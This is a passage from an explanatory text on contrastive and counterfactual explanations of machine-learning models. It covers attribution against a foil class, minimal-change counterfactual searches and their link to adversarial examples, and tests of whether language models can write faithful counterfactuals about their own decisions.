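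The method also can detect only factors that the last layer represents linearly. Removing the directions associated with negation gave inconclusive results, and Jacovi and colleagues suspect that negation was not detectable in that layer even though the model used it. They instead rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand to include a negation without changing the meaning. This produced an average effect of 0.195 for contradiction over entailment and 0.051 for contradiction over neutral. Failing to find a factor in the last layer therefore does not rule out that an earlier layer used it.

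### Why this word and not another

A language model chooses its next token, a word or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates. That choice depends on grammar, tense and meaning, among other things, and an ordinary attribution mixes them together. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives most weight to "from", which explains why the verb ends in "-ing". A contrastive explanation of why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and with "walking" as the foil it highlights "stop".

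Yin and Neubig adapted three standard methods. If *q*(fact) and *q*(foil) are the model's outputs for the two tokens, such as their logits, and *x*(*i*) is the vector for input token *i*, the contrastive scores are:

- **Gradient norm:** the total size of the gradient of *q*(fact) − *q*(foil) with respect to *x*(*i*). It has no sign, so it cannot show which token the input favours.
- **Gradient times input:** the same gradient multiplied by *x*(*i*), which is positive for the fact and negative for the foil.
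- **Erasure:** the drop in *q*(fact) − *q*(foil) when token *i* is blanked out. This measures a real change in the output but requires a fresh run for every token.

They tested these scores on pairs of sentences in which one word determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 sets of such pairs, contrastive scores generally ranked the determining word higher than ordinary scores did, for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the determining word and the prediction. But the researchers used their knowledge of English to decide which word counted as the correct evidence, and a model could have picked the correct pronoun from some other cue.

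Their user study tested simulatability. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw prompts with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. The model was wrong on half the prompts, so participants could not succeed just by knowing English.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% | – |
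| Gradient times input | 64.00% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.62% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrast significantly improved the accuracy of participants' guesses, but only by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Contrastive erasure increased perceived usefulness much more, by 18 points. On the model's mistakes, where an explanation would be most valuable, participants with contrastive explanations guessed correctly barely more than half the time.

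Research on circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task, also uses differences between logits. In a transformer, the vector that reaches the output layer is the sum of contributions from the network's components. If the final normalisation step is held fixed, multiplying each contribution by *u*, the difference between two tokens' output weights, gives that component's share of the margin. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a component that promotes verbs in general would raise the logits of "are" and "is" equally and so add nothing to the margin. A component that passes on the singular noun "cabinet" might shift the margin towards "is". This calculation measures only direct effects on the output. To include indirect effects, researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on another prompt, run the rest of the network and measure how much the logit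 difference changes.

### When contrast changes little

Naming a foil does not always change an explanation much. Eberle and colleagues found that annotators marked fewer words when a question named a foil, and they also compared contrastive and ordinary attributions from nine language models. On medical biographies with five possible occupations, the rank correlation between the two kinds of attribution was 0.88 to 0.93 for the three sizes of RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. On reviews that were either positive or negative, the correlation exceeded 0.99.

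The result for two classes makes sense if evidence for one class is already evidence against the other. Wang and Wang prove that a linear classifier with a single output for "positive" learns weights equivalent to the difference between the two classes' weights in a linear classifier with two outputs. An ordinary attribution for the single output is therefore already contrastive.

With more classes, the contrastive and ordinary attributions were more alike when the model was more certain. The toy classifier suggests why. Dentist's ordinary attribution is (6, 2, 0), and subtracting the attribution for accountant, which scores far lower, gives a similar (6, 2, −1). Subtracting the one for surgeon, a close second, gives (0, 2, −1). Contrast is most informative when the foil scores close to the fact and shares much of its evidence.

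The most important word can also differ between ordinary and contrastive attributions that are highly correlated. For one nurse's biography, RoBERTa's ordinary attribution ranked "worked" highest, while the contrastive one ranked "abortion" highest.

Eberle and colleagues also compared the models' attributions with the words people had marked. Over all occupations, naming a foil changed the agreement by at most 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement, so contrastive attributions were no closer to human explanations than ordinary ones. They could still be faithful to the models, which may use evidence that people would not cite. For example, the models' five highest-scoring words for nurses and surgeons included gendered words, but the annotators had marked no gendered words.

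### How the foil shapes the answer

The choice of foil can determine whether a hidden motivation is visible. The toy classifier labelled the woman with the values (2, 1, 3) a dentist after taking 2 points off surgeon for "she". The pronoun contributes 2 points to dentist's margin of 1 over surgeon, but nothing to its margin of 5 over accountant. Both contrasts are correct, but an investigator who had asked only about accountant would have missed the pronoun's effect.

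Jacovi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on biographies from 27 professions. They masked names and pronouns and calculated the effect for every possible foil. When the model had predicted "paralegal", the average effect was 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" and only 0.02 against "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. The model appears to use gender mainly to separate professions that are otherwise similar, although the tiny effect for "composer" may partly reflect how far that class scored below "paralegal". When the model had predicted "attorney", the effect against "paralegal" was slightly negative, so names and pronouns had on average favoured "paralegal".

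The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers remove gender. When Jacovi and colleagues removed every direction in the last layer from which a linear classifier could detect gender, the effect for paralegal over attorney was 0.804, nearly eight times as large as with masking. Masking may leave other clues to gender in the text. Removing directions may take out too much, since a direction that separates paralegals from attorneys will also help predict gender in data where most paralegals are women. Both results indicate that gender matters to this choice, but how much it matters is uncertain.

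Patterns among the thousands of possible foils can also be informative. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils for common words according to which parts of the prompt GPT-2 used to reject them. For the model's word "he", feminine pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself" formed a group. For "black", other colours fell into one group and nationalities such as "Asian" and "Italian" into another, so the explanation for "black" depended on whether the alternative was a colour or a nationality.

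Subtracting one class's evidence from another's hides any factor that affects both scores equally. If the toy classifier took 2 points off both dentist and surgeon for the word "she", the pronoun would cancel from dentist minus surgeon, just as the workplace does. It could still determine whether a woman was labelled a dentist or an accountant, but only a contrast with accountant would show this.

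## Searching for the smallest change that would flip the classification

Heat maps and subtracted evidence describe a model's scores for an unchanged input. A counterfactual search changes the input until the model's output becomes the foil, and that change is the explanation. For instance, someone denied a loan by a bank's model might learn that they would have been approved with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

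### What the search minimises

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed what became the baseline way of computing such explanations. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error on fixed examples. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example. For an original input *x*, it looks for the changed input *x*′ that solves

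min over *x*′, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- ***f*(*x*′)** is the model's output for the changed input and ***y*′** is the output the investigator wants. The squared gap between them is zero when the model gives exactly that output.
- ***d*(*x*, *x*′)** is the distance between the changed input and the original.
- **λ** sets how much a wrong output costs relative to a large change. If λ is tiny, the cheapest solution is to leave the input alone. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for *x*′, raise λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to *y*′.

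The first half of the formula corresponds to validity (the model outputs the foil for the changed input) and the second to minimality (how close the counterfactual is to the nearest input that also produces the foil). *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "validity" in this sense and calls the other aim "proximity". Running the model once is enough to check validity. Minimality is harder to establish for a neural network, because the search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from several random points and keep the best result, which may still not be the nearest counterfactual.

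Minimality matters because a counterfactual can otherwise include changes that don't affect the classification. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a loan applicant whose counterfactual makes the same changes as the nearest one but also changes her gender from female to male. The model may ignore gender entirely, but she would reasonably conclude that it had counted against her.

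### Distances in the toy classifier

The toy classifier is simple enough to find the nearest counterfactuals exactly. The dentist's biography has the values (2, 1, 1), and its margin over surgeon is 1. With *u* as the difference between the two classes' weights, here (0, 2, −1), the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to *u*. The nearest tie in ordinary straight-line distance is therefore

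nearest tie = *x* − (margin / (*u* · *u*)) × *u*, at distance margin / √(*u* · *u*)

For surgeon this gives (2, 1, 1) − (1/5) × (0, 2, −1) = (2, 0.6, 1.2), at a distance of 1/√5, or 0.447. For accountant, *u* is (3, 2, −1) and the margin is 7, so the nearest tie is (0.5, 0, 1.5), at a distance of 7/√14, or 1.871.

| Input | Distance from the biography | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
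| (2, 1, 1), the biography | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| (2, 0.6, 1.2) | 0.447 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| (0.5, 0, 1.5) | 1.871 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0.6, 1.2) | 2.049 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At (0.5, 0, 1.5), dentist and accountant tie, but surgeon scores higher than both. The model would output "surgeon" there, so the point is not on the boundary between dentist and accountant. Accountant can tie for first only if the workplace count drops to 0, and the nearest input where it ties for first is (0, 0.6, 1.2), where all three classes tie.

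The same thing happens with real networks. In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues asked why a classifier read a handwritten digit as, say, a 4 and not a 9. A search that only required the two classes to be equally likely tended to end at an image where a third digit was more likely than either, and its explanations often showed traces of that digit. Their search adds constraints that keep every other class less likely than the fact and the foil. Without such constraints, an investigator needs to check every class's logit at the counterfactual.

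Distance gives some idea of how serious an alternative a foil was for the model. The attribution for "accountant" looked as normal as the one for "surgeon", but the smallest change that flips the classification to "accountant" is more than four times as large.

### How the choice of distance shapes the explanation

If the dental count has to be a whole number, 0.6 dental terms isn't a possible value. Deleting the only dental term then produces "surgeon" at a distance of 1, and raising the years score to just over 2 produces it at a distance of barely more than 1. The first change explains the original classification by the dentist's mention of root canals, and the second explains it by the dentist's inexperience.

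Another option is Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all the features and so tends to concentrate the change in a few of them. In the toy case (with fractions allowed again), minimizing it lowers the dental count to 0.5 and leaves the years score alone. Wachter and colleagues recommend this distance, but they first divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a value and the median), so changes count for less in features that vary widely. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 4 for years scores and 1 for dental counts. Raising the years score to 2 would then be a distance of 0.25, and lowering the dental count to 0.5 would be a distance of 0.5. The search would therefore change the years score instead, and the explanation would be inexperience, even though the classifier is the same.

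Wachter and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race, which the data record as black or white. They asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade. These are the answers for one black student whose prediction was below average:

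| | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes divided by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Unless the distance measure is adjusted for each variable's range, it treats a change of 2 in GPA as no larger than a change of 2 in the exam score, although GPAs span a much narrower range. With the unadjusted measure, the search gave one student a counterfactual GPA of −1.6. Wachter and colleagues also had to restrict race to its two recorded values, because the search otherwise set it to numbers such as −0.3.

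All three counterfactuals change the student's race. If race had made no difference to the prediction, leaving it unchanged would have made the total change smaller, so the nearest counterfactual can expose a factor that the ordinary explanation might omit. But the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network produced them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

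The toy classifier that penalises the surgeon class for the word "she" labelled a woman a dentist by a margin of 1, and lowering her dental count by 0.5 would produce a tie. A search using Manhattan distance would therefore report a change in dental terms unless swapping the pronoun counted as a distance of less than 0.5.

### The same search produces adversarial examples

When applied to images, the objective often produces a change that nobody can see. Computer security researchers deliberately search for such changes, and call the altered images adversarial examples. In one, a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat was altered so that a model classified it as an "airliner". Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that searching for counterfactuals and searching for adversarial examples are essentially the same under a suitable distance measure. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through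 the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for the two searches are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

Researchers disagree about what distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent and say the difference is in what the features mean to people. A loan applicant understands "income" but not a list of pixel values. Freiesleben objects that people also construct adversarial examples from meaningful features. He gives the example of an applicant who gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has.

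Freiesleben instead proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks like the original 3, but no adversarial examples. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual, as he defines it, is the nearest input with a different output, whereas an adversarial example doesn't have to be the nearest.

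He explains that image searches mostly find mistakes because realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and training images from different classes are far apart. The nearest input in another class is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output there is unreliable. Tables with a few features cause less trouble because models extrapolate better on them and researchers often limit the search to sensible values.

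An adversarial counterfactual is valid and may be minimal. It shows that the decision boundary is close, but it doesn't identify which visible part of the image kept the model from choosing the foil. Whether it is also faithful depends on why adversarial examples exist, which is controversial. Under one theory Freiesleben describes, models rely on patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If that is right, an invisible change may be a faithful explanation but useless to a human reader.

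### Many answers, some of them in isolated pockets

Several counterfactuals can be equally close to the original input, and a search usually returns only one. A classifier in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) switched from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair became darker, and also when the person grew a beard. The darker hair is an expected reason, but the beard suggests that the classifier counts signs of being male as evidence against "blond". An investigator who saw only the counterfactual with darker hair would not have learned this.

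Wachter and colleagues suggest showing people a varied set of counterfactuals. Restarting the search from random points can produce such a set, but sensitivity to the starting point is also a weakness. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that common search methods can return very different counterfactuals after a slight change to the original input, and that a developer could train a model to exploit this. A single search may therefore be a poor basis for comparing how a model treats two people.

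Some counterfactuals are also cut off from anything the model learned. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the foil class without crossing a decision boundary. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket of the foil class, with no training example inside, is unjustified. They looked for pockets as follows:

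1. Take a test case and find the nearest correctly classified training example from another class.
2. Scatter random points around the test case, out to the distance of that example, and run the model on them.
3. Link the points in the other class that are close together, and check whether each resulting cluster reaches a training example. Widen the area if a cluster might connect to an example farther out.

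| Data and model | Test cases with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Two half-moon shapes, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

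In the iris data, 41% of cases had an unjustified counterfactual nearby, but such counterfactuals were extremely rare. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the cases where at least a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Only 63% to 70% of the counterfactuals the methods found in the iris data were justified, compared with 94% to 98% in the recidivism data, where the searches mostly avoided unjustified counterfactuals even in these riskiest cases.

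The model really would output the foil in these pockets. A doctor who used an unjustified counterfactual to understand a diagnosis would learn something true about the software but nothing based on previous patients. Simple models can avoid this problem. Laugel and colleagues point out that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, and the toy classifier's regions are undivided for the same reason. Justification does not rule out adversarial examples, which also seemed to be connected to training data in the researchers' preliminary experiments.

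### When the generator supplies the explanation

A popular way to avoid invisible changes is to search only among realistic images. Feghahati and colleagues use a generator, a separate neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image:

1. Find a code whose image closely matches the original, and add back whatever small difference remains.
2. Move the code as little as possible until the classifier finds the fact and the foil equally likely and every other class less likely.
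3. Show the difference between the two images.

A small step in the generator's latent code changes a recognisable feature of the image. To make the classifier call a 4 a 9, for example, the search closes the gap at the top of the digit. However, the generator has learned its own associations. If most blonde people in its training photographs have light eyes, moving the code towards blonde hair may also lighten the eyes, whether or not the classifier uses eye colour.

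Feghahati and colleagues tested how much of an explanation comes from the classifier. They trained a digit classifier without any 8s and then gradually added them, which raised its accuracy on 8s from 0% to 99%. They kept the generator the same, but the answers to "why not 8?" came to look more like real 8s. In another experiment, they trained the generator on portraits in oval frames, and a faint oval appeared in explanations of a classifier trained on different photographs. The oval is plainly an artefact, but it was easy to recognise only because of its odd shape.

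Their best-known result concerns a classifier that sorted portraits into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men with 95% accuracy. When they asked why it had classified a woman as dark-haired rather than blonde, the explanation highlighted her eyes. They then lightened the eyes in a photograph by hand, which made "blonde" more probable, and concluded that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. Their graphs support only the weaker claim that eye colour influenced the output without determining it, because the probability of "dark-haired woman" stayed above 0.9 however light the eyes became. Even so, the manual edit is better evidence than the explanation that prompted it, because it did not involve the generator.

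Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show that knowing a counterfactual changes the classification isn't enough to decide which counterfactual to trust. They used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original, another produced what looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which uses a generator, produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

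Altmeyer and colleagues therefore call a counterfactual faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about the foil. They sample what the model has learned by starting from random inputs and repeatedly nudging them, with some added noise, to raise the foil's logit. A counterfactual's "unfaithfulness" is its average distance from these samples, and its "implausibility" is its average distance from real examples of the foil class. Their method, ECCCo, adds one term to the usual objective that rewards a high logit for the foil and another that penalises inputs about which the model is uncertain.

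The methods were tested on housing data with two groups of networks. One group had ordinary training, and the other was also trained to generate realistic examples of each class. Lower numbers are better.

| Networks | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
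| Also trained to generate | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to generate | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also trained to generate | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE halved implausibility but barely improved faithfulness, and the most faithful counterfactuals were the least realistic. For the other networks, REVISE and ECCCo did about equally well on both measures. So a realistic counterfactual is less likely to mislead if the model itself has learned what realistic examples look like.

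The comparison favours ECCCo because ECCCo raises the same logit that Altmeyer and colleagues use to produce their reference samples. The measure also depends only on the foil's logit. As with heat maps for a single class, an engineer could change that logit without changing any of the model's decisions.

Most recent work on images uses diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes several such methods. DiME steers the noise removal with the classifier's gradient for the foil. ACE starts with an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful to people. RCSB allows edits only in selected regions.

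According to *Looking in the mirror* (2025), diffusion methods that aim for realism often give explanations that do not match the classifier's decision logic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adds that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's boundary, the generator's assumptions about what images look like, or artefacts of the search. It also warns that a very realistic image may obscure the specific evidence the classifier used.

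One way to try to separate these possibilities is to test each counterfactual on another classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) counts a counterfactual as faithful only if it is realistic, its neighbours also belong to the foil class, and it differs from the original in the direction that leads straight across the decision boundary. These conditions can't be checked directly for large images, so the paper reports what share of the counterfactuals that flip the original classifier also flip a retrained copy.

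This test should catch changes that exploit accidents of one network's weights. It does not rule out adversarial examples, because those well past the decision boundary often transfer between models, as Freiesleben notes. It could also reject a correct explanation. If one network has learned an unusual reason for not choosing a class and its retrained copy has not, a counterfactual that reveals this reason will fail the test.

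### Editing text

Words are discrete, so searches on text replace words instead of making small continuous changes. Alexis Ross and colleagues introduced one such method, MiCE, in 2021. It trains a separate language model, the editor, to fill gaps in texts labelled with their class. MiCE then masks the words that most influence the classifier's output, has the editor fill the gaps with the foil class as the label, and runs the classifier on the result. It searches for the smallest share of masked words that still flips the output.

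Like an image generator, a model that edits text can remove evidence for one class while adding evidence for another. Suppose it replaces "root canals" with "hip replacements" and the output changes from "dentist" to "surgeon". The flip does not show whether removing the evidence for dentist or adding the evidence for surgeon would have been enough on its own. Deleting "root canals" and running the classifier again would help separate the two effects.

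In 2024, Stephen McAleese and Mark Keane compared five methods for explaining a text classifier and found a similar tension between realism and validity. Older methods that use the classifier's gradients to substitute words were good at changing its output. Newer methods based on large language models wrote more natural text, but their edits often failed to change the output.

A chatbot's answer has no class to flip. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, therefore let the user supply a function *g* that scores how much a new response differs from the old one in some respect. For a prompt *x*₀, their search solves

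minimise *f*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, LLM(*x*₀), LLM(*x*)) ≥ δ

Here LLM(*x*) is the model's response to an edited prompt *x*, *f* counts the prompt pieces the search has masked and refilled, and δ is the threshold score for a contrast. One choice of *g* uses a classifier to judge whether the new response contradicts the original, and another measures whether the new response is less helpful.

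The simpler version of the search, m-CELL, tries replacing each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the replacement with the best score and repeats. The full version, CELL, can make only a fixed number of calls to the model, which it divides between trying new edits and improving promising ones. Luss and colleagues tested both on 500 prompts about moral questions, using two Llama 3.1 models. With the prompts cut into two-word pieces, CELL found a contradictory response for 71% of prompts with the smaller model and 79% with the larger one, compared with 59% and 66% for m-CELL. The edits amounted to about a quarter of the prompt's length. CELL found a less helpful response more often, for 95% of prompts with either model.

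In one example, a model declined to give a useful answer about the worst part of its job but answered informatively when the prompt said "most important" instead of "worst". Luss and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's guardrails. That may be right, but a person would also answer these two questions differently. An edit reveals more about the model when it shouldn't change the correct answer.

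Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with a baseline in which they asked a language model to rewrite the prompt once so that it would elicit a contradictory response. Across a range of temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, CELL's prompts produced contradictions 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the baseline.

CELL could try many prompts and keep the best, which gave it an advantage but also made chance successes more likely. If a model had a 10% chance of contradicting its first answer regardless of the edit, ten attempts would yield at least one contradiction about 65% of the time. CELL's contradiction score does not correct for this, because it compares the new response with the original, not with a second response to the unedited prompt. Running the original and edited prompts several more times would show whether the edit had changed the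 answer.

In the baseline, the model whose answers needed explaining also rewrote the prompts. The baseline's low score therefore shows that the model seldom found an edit that would reverse its own answer in a single attempt.

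## Language models that write their own counterfactuals

CELL's baseline skipped the search and asked the model to rewrite its own prompt. Researchers also study this shortcut as an explanation method in its own right, because it requires only a conversation with the model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the prediction to change, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. The clinician can't tell from the reply whether this is true, but could check by running the model again with the blood pressure changed to 110.

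### Predict, edit, classify again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced a test that later studies have adapted:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. Ask the same model to edit the input as little as possible so that it would give the foil instead.
3. Start a new conversation, show the model only the edited input, and see whether it gives the foil.

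In one example, Llama 2 answered that a biology graduate was a poor fit for a senior software engineering job. When asked to change the résumé by five words or fewer so that the answer would be yes, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. It answered yes to the edited résumé in a new conversation, so changing the degree was enough to change the answer.

Madsen and colleagues call an edit that passes the test "faithful", though strictly the test measures validity, not minimality. They applied it to Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models on four tasks. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon did not do well on any of them. Rewording the request made little difference to the largest Llama 2 model's results.

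They kept only inputs that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that had mislabelled a favourable review as negative and was then asked to make it negative could have passed without changing a word. The results therefore exclude the model's mistakes, which are the cases an investigator most wants to understand.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar procedure to three small models, using film reviews and food recall notices, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The models' counterfactuals could be faithful and stay close to the original text, but somebody had to check each one.

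### Why the conversation has to be new

A model that can still see the request to produce "surgeon" may answer "surgeon" for that reason alone. Madsen and colleagues gave this as their reason for starting a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much it matters. They had seven open models write counterfactuals on six datasets, then classified each edit both in a new conversation and in the original one. These are some of the larger differences:

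| Task | Model | Valid in a new conversation | Valid in the original conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Mistral 24B | 0% | 86% |
| School mathematics | Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Predicting income | Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 99% |
| Decisions about individuals | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% |
| Film reviews | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 54% |

The mathematics results would look respectable if the edits were checked in the original conversation. One problem describes a box that holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Its weight triples, increases by 2 pounds and then doubles to 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. That makes the correct answer 22, whereas 3.5 pounds would have made it 25. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26.

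The example suggests two possible causes of a low score in mathematics, and neither is strong evidence about the model's self-knowledge. The model may fail to write a problem with the right answer, or it may write one and then fail to solve it, particularly as the researchers asked for the answer without any working.

The original conversation sometimes lowers validity, as the last two rows show, so researchers can't correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount. Two of the figures may also have been swapped. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked models to identify the decisive parts of each problem before editing them, Mistral 24B scored 74% in a new conversation and only 1% in the original one, while the other six models all showed the opposite pattern in mathematics.

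### Comparing edits with the true boundary

Nobody can list every possible edit of a film review, so nobody knows which valid edit is the nearest. Mayne and colleagues got around this with three datasets small enough to enumerate:

- **Income:** whether someone earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations).
- **House prices:** whether a house costs more than $1,500,000, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations).
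- **Heart disease:** whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

They ran seven models on every combination to get each model's complete decision boundary. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They were testing only whether a model could predict its own answers, so it didn't matter whether those answers about incomes or hearts were right.

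They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which divides each feature's change by that feature's range and averages the results over all *p* features:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*p*) × Σ |*x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*)| / range(*k*), with the sum taken over every feature *k*

A change of sex counts as 1. The distance therefore runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite corners of the dataset. Excess distance is how much farther the model went than it needed to:

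excess distance = *d*(*x*, the model's edit) − *d*(*x*, the nearest input that gets the foil)

Suppose a model predicts that a 40-year-old with a high school diploma earns less than $50,000, and the smallest change that would flip the prediction is an associate's degree, four steps up a 24-level education scale. Distance is the average of the changes in age and education, each as a fraction of its range, so the distance here is half of 4/23, or 0.087. If the model instead proposes a 50-year-old with a doctorate, education changes by 8/23 and age by 10/79. The distance is then 0.237, which is 0.150 more than the minimum.

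Mayne and colleagues used two requests. In the first, they asked only for revised data that would have changed the model's answer. In the second, they asked for the smallest such change, explained Gower's distance and told the model to place the revised data just across its own decision boundary. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated from valid edits only.

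| Data | Request | Valid edits | Excess distance | Exactly the nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97.1% | 0.127 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36.3% | 0.019 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 95.6% | 0.363 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 19.6% | 0.026 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 97.9% | 0.357 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27.1% | 0.021 | 14.4% |

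When the models could make any change, they nearly always flipped their answers, but they changed the inputs far more than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1,500,000, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Llama 3.3 70B often turned low earners into people aged 30 to 50 with a bachelor's degree.

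When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly made edits too small to cross the decision boundary. Over all three datasets, the share of edits that were exactly the smallest that would change the prediction rose only from 2.89% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The small excess distances in these rows do not by themselves show that the models can locate the boundary. A procedure that used no information about the boundary and always moved one step towards the foil would fail on most inputs, but it would succeed on the few already next to the boundary, with an excess distance close to zero. Mayne and colleagues likewise attribute the models' near-perfect successes to inputs that happened to be close to the boundary.

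The trade-off between validity and minimality persisted with other distance measures and with 20 rewordings of each request, although those checks covered only Llama 3.3 70B. It also persisted across all seven models when they sampled answers more randomly.

### Predicting one's own answers

Mayne and colleagues then tested one possible reason for the models' difficulty, that a model has no stable boundary to find. They wrote 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on each, with random sampling to make its answers vary more. Its predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

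Another possibility was that the models couldn't work out distances. Given one house and four alternatives, the models without extended reasoning picked the closest alternative 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor arithmetic may therefore have hurt those models. The two DeepSeek-R1 models scored about 99% and 100%, and o3 scored 100%, but none of the three found valid small edits even half the time.

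To write a counterfactual just across its decision boundary without running itself again, a model must also predict how it would answer inputs it hasn't seen. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the larger DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to make such predictions. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, often as though some other system would set the price.

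Mayne and colleagues next gave the model a six-step plan that required it to consider at least five candidate edits and predict its own answer to each. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, while excess distance worsened from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the model started with a 10,000-square-foot house, removed 500 square feet and predicted that it would now price the house below $1,500,000. Many of its self-predictions seemed wrong, but the researchers did not count how many, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate self-prediction can be. They suspect that ordinary training doesn't encourage this skill, because it never rewards a model for predicting its answer in a separate conversation.

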